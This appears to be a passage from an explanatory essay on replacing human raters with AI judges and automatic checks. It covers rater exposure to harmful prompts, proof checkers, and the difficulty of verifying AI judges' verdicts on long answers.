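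The case for replacing human raters is strongest when the work would harm them. If people had made Anthropic's 182,831 comparisons, they would have read about 366,000 answers to provocative prompts, even with one rater per pair. People were still exposed to some of this material because they wrote many of the prompts and compared the finished assistants. Bai and colleagues hoped their method would reduce the need for an "army of human red teamers". They also warned that it could lead developers to release models that people had hardly observed, leaving users to discover the faults. Automatic checks on mathematics and code expose nobody to disturbing text.

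Automatic checks also do the most to reduce people's need to understand outputs. A proof checker can check every step of a 400-page proof. People still have to understand the statement being proved, but that is usually much shorter than the proof.

AI judges can read programs that no human rater has time for, but they leave the harder problem of checking whether their verdicts are right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried this on a small scale by asking two experienced annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, to compare the same revised answers that the AI judge had compared. The answers were so long, and varied so much in subject, that the annotators found the task extremely difficult, and the researchers gave up on checking those verdicts by hand.
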